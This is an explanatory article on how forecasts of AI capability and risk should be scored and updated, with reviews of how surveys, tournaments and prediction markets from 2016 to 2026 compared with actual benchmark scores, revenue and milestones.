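# How forecasts of AI risk should change when AI outperforms predictions

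## What is a capability surprise, and how is its size measured?

A capability surprise is a measured result from an AI system to which a recorded forecast had given low probability, whether the system did better or worse than expected. A possible example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that opened on April 20, 2026. Respondents predicted how long a software task, in hours of human work, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The typical expert, proven forecaster and member of the public all answered between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

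People usually base their estimates of the danger from AI on what they expect it will soon be able to do, so if those expectations prove wrong, the estimates may need to change too. For the research organisation RAND's study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Over five years, its expected arrival had moved from around mid-century towards the near term in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They also found that too few forecasts have known outcomes to tell which forecasters deserve trust.

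### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that anyone can check later has a question, a date, a procedure for settling the question (the resolution rule), and the probabilities the forecaster gives to all the possible outcomes (the predictive distribution).

The question in the May example concerned METR's time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, or estimates this when it has no reliable measurement. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon, which is shorter, is where it crosses 80%. A three-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, not how long the agent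 works, which is usually much less.

Resolution rules differ in how much they leave to judgement. On the prediction market Manifold, *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* resolves as yes if METR estimates a time horizon of at least 3 hours at 80% reliability for some model during 2026. This rule seems to leave little to judgement, but one trader expected the question to end without an answer, because METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the newest models and METR might not bother to publish an estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's question on artificial general intelligence resolves when more than half of its own panel agrees that such a system exists. The panel can still vote after a particular test becomes too easy, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the technology.

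The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave an example of a predictive distribution on January 14, 2026, when she forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. That trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours. She suspected that recent growth was faster, so she chose a median of 24 hours, the value she thought the outcome equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. The range between them is her 60% interval, because she gave the outcome a 60% chance of falling inside it and a 20% chance of falling on each side.

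Surveys often collect the same kind of numbers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel behind the May example, which began with 339 experts. The median expert gave a middle estimate that 18% of American work hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030, and a 25th percentile of 9%, meaning a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

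Charts of expert opinion often show the spread of the experts' medians. This spread leaves out how unsure each expert is, so it is not an interval for the outcome. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between forecasters made up 51% of the total variation in their panel's forecasts and each forecaster's own uncertainty made up the other 49%, so the spread of medians would miss about half of the panel's uncertainty.

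### Benchmarks, and the people who forecast them

Most capability forecasts concern a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days, and the score is the percentage solved. Once models score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

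Percentage scores on different tests also can't be compared directly. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, is clearly harder than the older multiple-choice test MMLU, but nobody can easily say by how much. METR addressed this by measuring tasks by how long they take people, which puts tasks of a few seconds and tasks of many hours on one scale. This is a large part of why forecasters like the time horizon.

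The choice of benchmark affects how often surprises occur. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, specific abilities can appear abruptly while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A forecast of that one skill could have been badly wrong in a year when a forecast of average performance was about right. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

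Several kinds of people make these forecasts, and their records are not equally easy to check:

- Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. Most of those on the panel earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored.
- Domain experts know the subject but need have no forecasting record. The panel's experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists.
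- Survey respondents answer a questionnaire, often once and in large numbers. Their answers can be sensitive to wording: Sarma and colleagues report that a change of framing alone can shift a survey's estimate by ten to fifteen years.
- Modellers derive dates from trends in computing power, investment or test scores, so that a reader can at least see which assumption produced which date.
- Company leaders make the boldest statements, and seldom with a distribution attached. Murphy and colleagues summarise them as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, a pace that most of their panel rejected.

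AI systems have joined the list, and Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, built a benchmark to test how well they forecast.

### Three measures of surprise

The simplest measure of a surprise is the percentile at which the outcome fell in the forecaster's distribution. Suppose METR had reported a horizon of 30 hours at the end of 2026. That is six hours above Cotra's median but well inside her interval, at about the 64th percentile if we fill in the rest of her distribution with a bell curve on the logarithm of the hours. Missing the median is not a surprise as long as the outcome lies inside the interval, because half of all outcomes should fall above a good median. A forecaster who hit the median every time would be stating far too much uncertainty.

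A figure of 100 hours, by contrast, would fall at about the 99th percentile of the same curve. That percentile deserves some caution, because Cotra stated only three points and everything beyond 40 hours depends on the curve drawn through them. Most recorded forecasts give the least detail in the tails, where surprises fall.

Surprisal measures, in bits, how unlikely a forecaster thought an event was before it happened. If the forecaster gave the event probability *p*, its surprisal is log₂(1/*p*). An event given 50% has a surprisal of one bit, the same as a coin landing heads, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. An event given 5% has a surprisal of log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, which is slightly more than four heads in a row. Surprisals of independent events add up, so two such events total about 8.6 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 400.

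For a continuous quantity such as hours, the probability of any exact value is practically zero, so one has to use the probability of a range, such as "100 hours or more". Ideally, one chooses the range before seeing the result, because a narrow range chosen afterwards can make almost any outcome look astonishing.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For the event given 5% that happens, the score is (0.05 − 1)², or 0.90. (Brier's original version also adds the squared error for the event's not happening, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so it is worth checking which one a tournament uses.)

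| Probability given to what happened | Surprisal (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 1.00 |

In the bottom rows, as the probability given to the event falls from 5% to 0.1%, the Brier score barely changes, while surprisal more than doubles. Surprisal is better for judging how strange a single result was. The Brier score works well for grading a forecaster over many ordinary questions, and one very wrong forecast cannot dominate the average.

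Both scores reward forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is due to chance and no forecaster can reduce it, while the first is zero only when the forecaster states the true probability.

The top row of the table shows the May example. While the Manifold question was still open, its market price implied an 86% chance of a 3-hour horizon during 2026, so the result had a surprisal of about a fifth of a bit relative to that forecast. Nobody can compute its surprisal relative to the panel's forecast, because the published medians come without intervals. The panel had also forecast the longest horizon of the whole year, and a result in May gives only a lower bound on that. The date made the result seem startling, but the panel had given no probability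 for May. The same measurement can therefore be a surprise relative to one forecast and nearly expected relative to another, which is why the definition ties a surprise to a particular recorded forecast.

A single score is also weak evidence about the forecaster. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur, can be measured only over many questions. About one in twenty of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 5% should happen, and about 60% of outcomes should fall inside the forecaster's 60% intervals. If one forecaster's "70%" events happen 70% of the time and another's happen 60% of the time, it takes roughly ninety independent questions for that gap to be twice the typical sampling error. Few people have close to ninety resolved forecasts about AI.

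### Capability forecasts and risk forecasts

The forecasts discussed so far are capability forecasts, which predict what AI will be able to do by some date. A risk forecast gives the probability of a harm. Researchers have long asked for both together. In a 2012–2013 questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and what risks they saw in it (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

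Many capability forecasts can be checked against test scores within a year or two, but most forecasts of the gravest harms cannot be scored in any useful way. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 5%. If no catastrophe happens by then, their surprisals are 0.01 and 0.07 bits, which is too small a difference to show much about who was the better forecaster. If one does happen, the difference is large, but nobody may be left to score the forecasts. Forecasts of frequent, countable harms, such as the number of reported frauds of a certain type in a year, are an exception, because forecasters can build up a track record on them.

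A capability score also cannot replace the missing risk score. Sarma and colleagues distinguish what AI can do from its deployment and from the transformation of society, and survey respondents seem to expect these at very different times. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116.

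### Four possible causes

A result that was given a low probability can happen for four reasons. It may be chance, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see about one in twenty of the events they give a 5% probability happen. The measurement may be faulty. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its time horizons. The forecaster may have put a wrong number into a sound model, for instance by correctly assuming steady doubling but using too long a doubling time. Or the model itself may be wrong, so that no choice of numbers would have made it fit, which statisticians call model misspecification.

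These are hard to tell apart in practice, as Cotra's forecast shows. In February 2026, about five weeks after she recorded it, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than double the previous leader's five. By early March Cotra guessed that the time horizon would be above 100 hours at the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. In January she had given that about a 1% chance. Some of the jump could have been measurement error, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and METR had estimated, rather than measured, many of the human times for the longest tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Cotra's doubling time could also have been wrong, as she had half suspected in January.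 But she also took seriously a colleague's conjecture that would invalidate the forecasting model itself. Projects of several months tend to break into pieces of a few days or weeks, so an agent that reliably handles the pieces might, with other agents to manage them, handle the whole project. The time horizon would then grow faster than any exponential trend instead of doubling at a steady pace.

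## How did forecasts made between 2016 and 2023 turn out?

Cotra's January 2026 forecast began to look too low within five weeks. A group of paid forecasters made a similar mistake in 2021, which became apparent after ten months. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, offered them prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind for predicting the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could later check their intervals as well as their medians.

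### Test scores

Two of the four benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, which models must answer without being given options. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, from high-school to professional level. When the contest opened, the best model solved 6.9% of MATH. The forecasters expected this to rise to 12.7% in 2022, about 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought these forecasts were too optimistic and doubted that his own range for 2025 would have included 50%.

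| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The last row shows robustness, measured as how often a system still classifies a picture correctly after someone has altered it slightly to fool the system. Robustness improved more slowly than forecast, which worried Steinhardt because it is closer to safety than the other three abilities. But the shortfall was about four points on one test and lay inside the interval, so it is weak evidence that safety in general was falling behind.

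The size of the error on MATH depended partly on the date the question closed. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper point out in *Language models surprised us* (Planned Obsolescence, 2023) that the record score came from a single paper, on a Google model called Minerva, published one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, so if the question had closed two days earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. When progress comes in jumps, the error on any one date is partly luck. Even so, the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, because they had not expected a score of 50% until about 2025.

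The contest itself may have caused some of the overconfidence. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, split across four yearly questions and some sixty or seventy participants, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, for a separate MATH forecast without that limit. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

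In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The best scores by that June were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that these fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions and combines them, did slightly better. Steinhardt judged only his own forecasts and those from Metaculus to be well calibrated. Hypermind's forecasters came last because the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated at the time that combining two published methods would give 74.2%.

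Steinhardt ranked two groups from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large 2022 contest, between these, with the AI experts above the superforecasters. This part of the ranking is less certain because the tournament's questions covered 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so he used newer Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the outcome. In August 2023 these gave a 50% chance that the 2024 score on MMLU would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH the figures were 25% and 15%. If the groups' forecasts had matched those on Metaculus, each figure would have been 5%. Steinhardt was also grading his own forecasts, and he had only two outcomes to grade them on.

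Unlike most forecasters, he compared his published reasons with what happened. Most of the sources of improvement he had listed for MATH did appear, and they had about the effect he expected. He had overlooked that newer models would train on more data, and that a new record-holder might be worse than its predecessor in some respect. For example, the 2023 record-holder had trained on far less extra mathematics text than Minerva. Such a check helps distinguish a sound forecast from a lucky one when there are too few results for statistical analysis.

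The Hypermind forecasters' longest-range prediction for MATH was also too low. They had expected 52% accuracy by the middle of 2025, but a Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on January 1 of that year.

### The same people on AI and on climate technology

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons as well as AI, so its results can help show whether forecasters underestimate AI in particular or change in general. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions on 172 questions, some for 2024 and others for as late as 2100. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues,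 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that these four months barely changed either group's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the outcomes concerned AI capabilities: scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems achieved the gold-medal performance in July 2025. The probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and the surprisals are calculated from them.

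| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprisal (bits) | Domain experts | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |

The Olympiad result was a capability surprise for both groups, though the experts had thought it almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had. The score on QuALITY hardly surprised the experts.

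The columns add up to about 15 bits for the superforecasters and 9 for the experts. These sums overstate the surprise because the four outcomes weren't independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who was wrong about that in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four.

These forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

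On these questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them look more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Knowledge of the subject may have helped the experts on AI, but a general tendency to expect fast progress would have produced the same results.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough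 to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules that expect more of the same are hard to beat on such questions. So the average over 38 questions doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold, but it does show that participants' judgement, on the whole, added no information beyond the trend. Participants' accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to their beliefs about the dangers of the coming century.

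### Lists of milestones

The oldest large set of predictions should show most clearly whether forecasters always underestimated AI, because it has had the longest time to go wrong. In 2016 Katja Grace, founder of the research project AI Impacts, asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do 32 specific things, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. About a fifth of them, 352 people, replied. For each milestone, respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

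In February 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared the median answers with events. By its estimate the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and 10 had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, where answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. The review then tested for bias by moving all the predicted dates:

| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
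|---|---|
| All waiting times 1.5 times longer | 0.26 |
| All waiting times 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.21 |
| All waiting times 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| All waiting times 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

Shortening the waiting times made the score worse, so the researchers had not been uniformly too cautious. Randomly shuffling the predictions among the milestones gave a score of 0.31, so the researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come sooner.

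These scores are imprecise because the reviewer rounded most probabilities down to the nearest of the three that respondents had given, and often had little evidence for deciding whether AI had met a milestone. After readers objected to his decisions on the game StarCraft and on explaining moves in a game, he reversed both, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21.

Scott Alexander graded the same survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found the errors evenly split, with six milestones reached earlier than the median date and six later. Rethink Priorities and Planned Obsolescence both noticed that AI had moved faster than the surveyed researchers expected at writing text and code, and slower at playing games and controlling robots. The survey was about right overall partly because these opposite errors cancelled out. The researchers expected AI to be able to write a simple sorting program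 in Python in 2026, but it could do so in 2021. They were also 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and by Alexander's account it had not.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents, and this time the forecasts were poor. Alexander counted nine milestones that came before the median predicted date and none that came after. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

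The count of nine milestones early and none late is weaker evidence against the 2022 survey than it seems, because the survey's earliest median date was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023, when no milestone could yet have been late. A more serious problem is that several of the milestones had already been met before the survey. For example, an AI system had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected the equivalent milestone in 2027. The question may have confused people, since they wouldn't expect a survey to ask about the future date of something that had already happened. But ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey, met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

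Alexander suggests that much the same population did well in 2016 and badly in 2022 because many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a task's difficulty, rather than predicting a date. They might have chosen about three years for an easy task, five to ten for a middling one and fifty for a hard one. People who answer this way will give a date six years later if they are asked six years later, whereas people predicting a fixed date will not change it. The median milestone moved back by three years between the two surveys, about halfway between these two patterns. If Alexander is right, the success of 2016 was partly luck, because AI happened to achieve the medium-sounding tasks about when a standard answer from 2016 would have predicted.

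The effects of question wording support his view. In 2016 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but didn't expect all occupations to be fully automated until 2138, although Grace regarded the two as nearly the same question. Someone with a worked-out model of AI progress would be unlikely to give answers 77 years apart.

The researchers did respond to events. Sarma and colleagues report that in the next survey, a year later, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier. The median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal moved even further between the first two surveys, from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 survey. Both dates were far too late. AI was proving dozens of new theorems by mid-2026, when Cotra reviewed her January prediction that no AI would get a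 paper into a top journal that year. She at first thought the prediction had clearly failed, but in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she found the case more ambiguous.

### Papers, chips and money

The evidence so far concerns what AI systems can do. Forecasters seem to make different errors when they predict related trends, such as the number of AI papers, the power of computers and the value of technology companies. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy, which also funded Steinhardt's contest, commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress. Its 111 questions ran for between six months and more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023.

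Open Philanthropy (2023) found the percentile at which each outcome fell in the Metaculus distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and across all 69 questions they were. Sorting the questions by type, however, showed that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers. They had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but by no more than chance would explain.

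This could mean that AI was improving surprisingly fast on tests while its effect on the world lagged behind, but the analysis itself contains reasons to doubt that. Some computing questions concerned the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of new papers in a six-month window may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also closed before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

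The forecasts were not very accurate, whether they expected too much or too little. Their average score was 0.70, where zero is no better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range, compared with an average of 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. When the forecasters expected too much, they tended to be badly wrong. The outcome fell below their 10th percentile more often than it fell between their 10th and 50th, but with calibrated forecasts it should fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. Metaculus did better in a wider analysis of its yes-or-no questions about AI, where its combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.18.

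Forecasts of computing power have also been too low. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that by 2023 the research group Epoch had already estimated a higher cost for an existing run. The price of computing had also fallen further than the superforecasters' 90% interval allowed.

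A few of these errors have simple causes. Some participants worked from outdated prices, so they predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. Many estimated the current cost of a large training run and multiplied it by a modest factor, which works poorly for a quantity that doubles every few months. Only about thirty superforecasters answered each of these questions, and too few AI experts did for Hadshar to analyse their answers separately.

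Forecasters in the two tournaments therefore erred in opposite directions on computing power. This may be partly because the questions covered different things, as the capacity of public supercomputers can grow slowly while a few companies spend much more on training. But that can't be the whole explanation, because both tournaments included questions on how much computing a dollar buys.

### The pattern of the misses

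Forecasters in this period most often underestimated progress on tests that a language model can take by itself, in mathematics, general knowledge, reading and programming. They overestimated progress in robotics, several games, supercomputers and climate technology, as well as the number of papers published. Adjusting every AI forecast toward faster progress by the same factor would have made the 2016 survey less accurate and the Metaculus forecasts of papers and supercomputers even less accurate.

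It is less clear who made the mistakes. Superforecasters gave lower forecasts than domain experts on every AI outcome in the tournament, and their strong records on geopolitics did not visibly help them. But the 2022 survey shows that expertise did not guarantee accuracy either. In 2021, Steinhardt expected less of AI than his paid forecasters did. A year later, he spent an hour on the question with his research group and wrote down his reasons, and his forecasts were among the best. He suspects that effort and incentives explain part of the difference between experts who forecast well and experts who don't. Selection could also explain some of it, because researchers who volunteer to publish a forecast may be the best informed.

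These studies also overlap, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate studies would. Steinhardt's contest, Metaculus and the tournament all included questions on MATH and MMLU, so the same few advances caused errors in several groups' forecasts. Minerva accounts for most of the error in the forecasts of MATH scores for 2022, GPT-4 set both of the records that Steinhardt scored forecasts against in 2023, and ChatGPT alone met five of the nine milestones that were reached earlier than the researchers had predicted. Most of the recorded errors in the 2021 and 2022 forecasts of AI's abilities follow from a failure to foresee how rapidly language models would improve.

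## How did forecasts made since late 2024 turn out?

By late 2024 forecasters had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they already knew about the rapid improvement in language models that had surprised them in 2021 and 2022. Some then predicted the next year's test scores quite accurately. They were less accurate about AI companies' revenue, and few expected AI to solve famous open problems in mathematics as soon as 2026.

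### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people gave usable answers. The research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Among them, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly, such as in human extinction.

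Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld has several hundred simple computer jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. The fifth benchmark was FrontierMath. AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models' dangerous abilities, on a scale from low to critical.

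| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |
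| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rises to medium | low | 60% likely | yes |
| OpenAI's model autonomy rating rises to medium | low | 65% likely | yes |
| OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rises to high | medium | 30% likely | yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion rating rises to high | medium | 40% likely | none: OpenAI dropped the category |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified by 7 points, and underestimated OSWorld by 13 and Cybench by 20. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations for the Cybench forecasts and found two likely causes of the error. Some respondents had judged the tasks hard without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test because doing so might draw scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified,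 respondents had argued that companies tune their models for this test and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI still thinks these arguments were right and is puzzled that the score stopped at 81%.

The overall FrontierMath forecast of 40% was less accurate than it looks, because it combines early answers that were much too low with later ones that were somewhat too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), o3 had already beaten the median prediction for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Epoch AI puts that earlier median about 30 points below the final score and the median of later answers about 10 points above it.

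Over a third of the respondents to each question also gave a usable 80% interval. On average across the five benchmarks, revenue and public concern, about 77% of these intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from calibrated forecasters. The share was lowest for revenue, at 58%. This is weak evidence, because all the intervals for a question are scored against the same outcome, and there are only seven outcomes, all from a single year.

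The median revenue forecast was little more than half the actual figure. AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure that was a few months old, but this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which from that starting point would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

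The answers on weapons are only weak evidence of another underestimate, because an event given 30% has a surprisal of just 1.7 bits and the outcome is debatable. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest expected at the time that nobody would be able to settle the question. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard of giving meaningful help to people with basic training in the subject.

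Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Their predictions on the benchmark questions were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces the next edition of the survey, which covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The final results won't be available until the end of the year. Revenue has again grown very fast, with OpenAI and Anthropic alone reaching $100 billion a year by July 2026.

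### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public, a wider range of people than AI Digest's readers. The institute has sent them a new set of questions about once a month since the summer of 2025. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first and the eighth set, so the organisers can track how the same people change their minds.

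These experts took AI seriously. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to assist with about four times the current share of work hours by 2030, and two and a half times as many adults to use it for daily companionship. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, reports that the average expert gives a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. (A commenter on the announcement thinks it misreports the answers to this question.) Even so, outcomes have already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts.

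| Question | Panel's median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | at least 33% in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Work done with AI help, end of 2025 | about 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 |
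| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% likely (experts) | happened in September 2026 |

In November and December 2025, the experts forecast scores on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. They didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. The question counts the best score achieved, so their forecast for 2026 was too low whatever happens later.

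However, the score is less impressive than a five-year error suggests. As a commenter pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means the model solved five. The previous best models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate was anywhere from about 12% to 62% could plausibly have solved five. The panel was also divided, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% by 2030.

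The forecasts of the time horizon look too low by a smaller margin. The panel expected the longest horizon, then 1.5 hours, to roughly double by the end of 2026, and it did so within three weeks. Superforecasters expected slightly faster growth than experts did. The difference was clearer when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In 2022, superforecasters had been more cautious than experts. The panel as a whole raised its estimates of AI's long-run impact in the nine months to May 2026.

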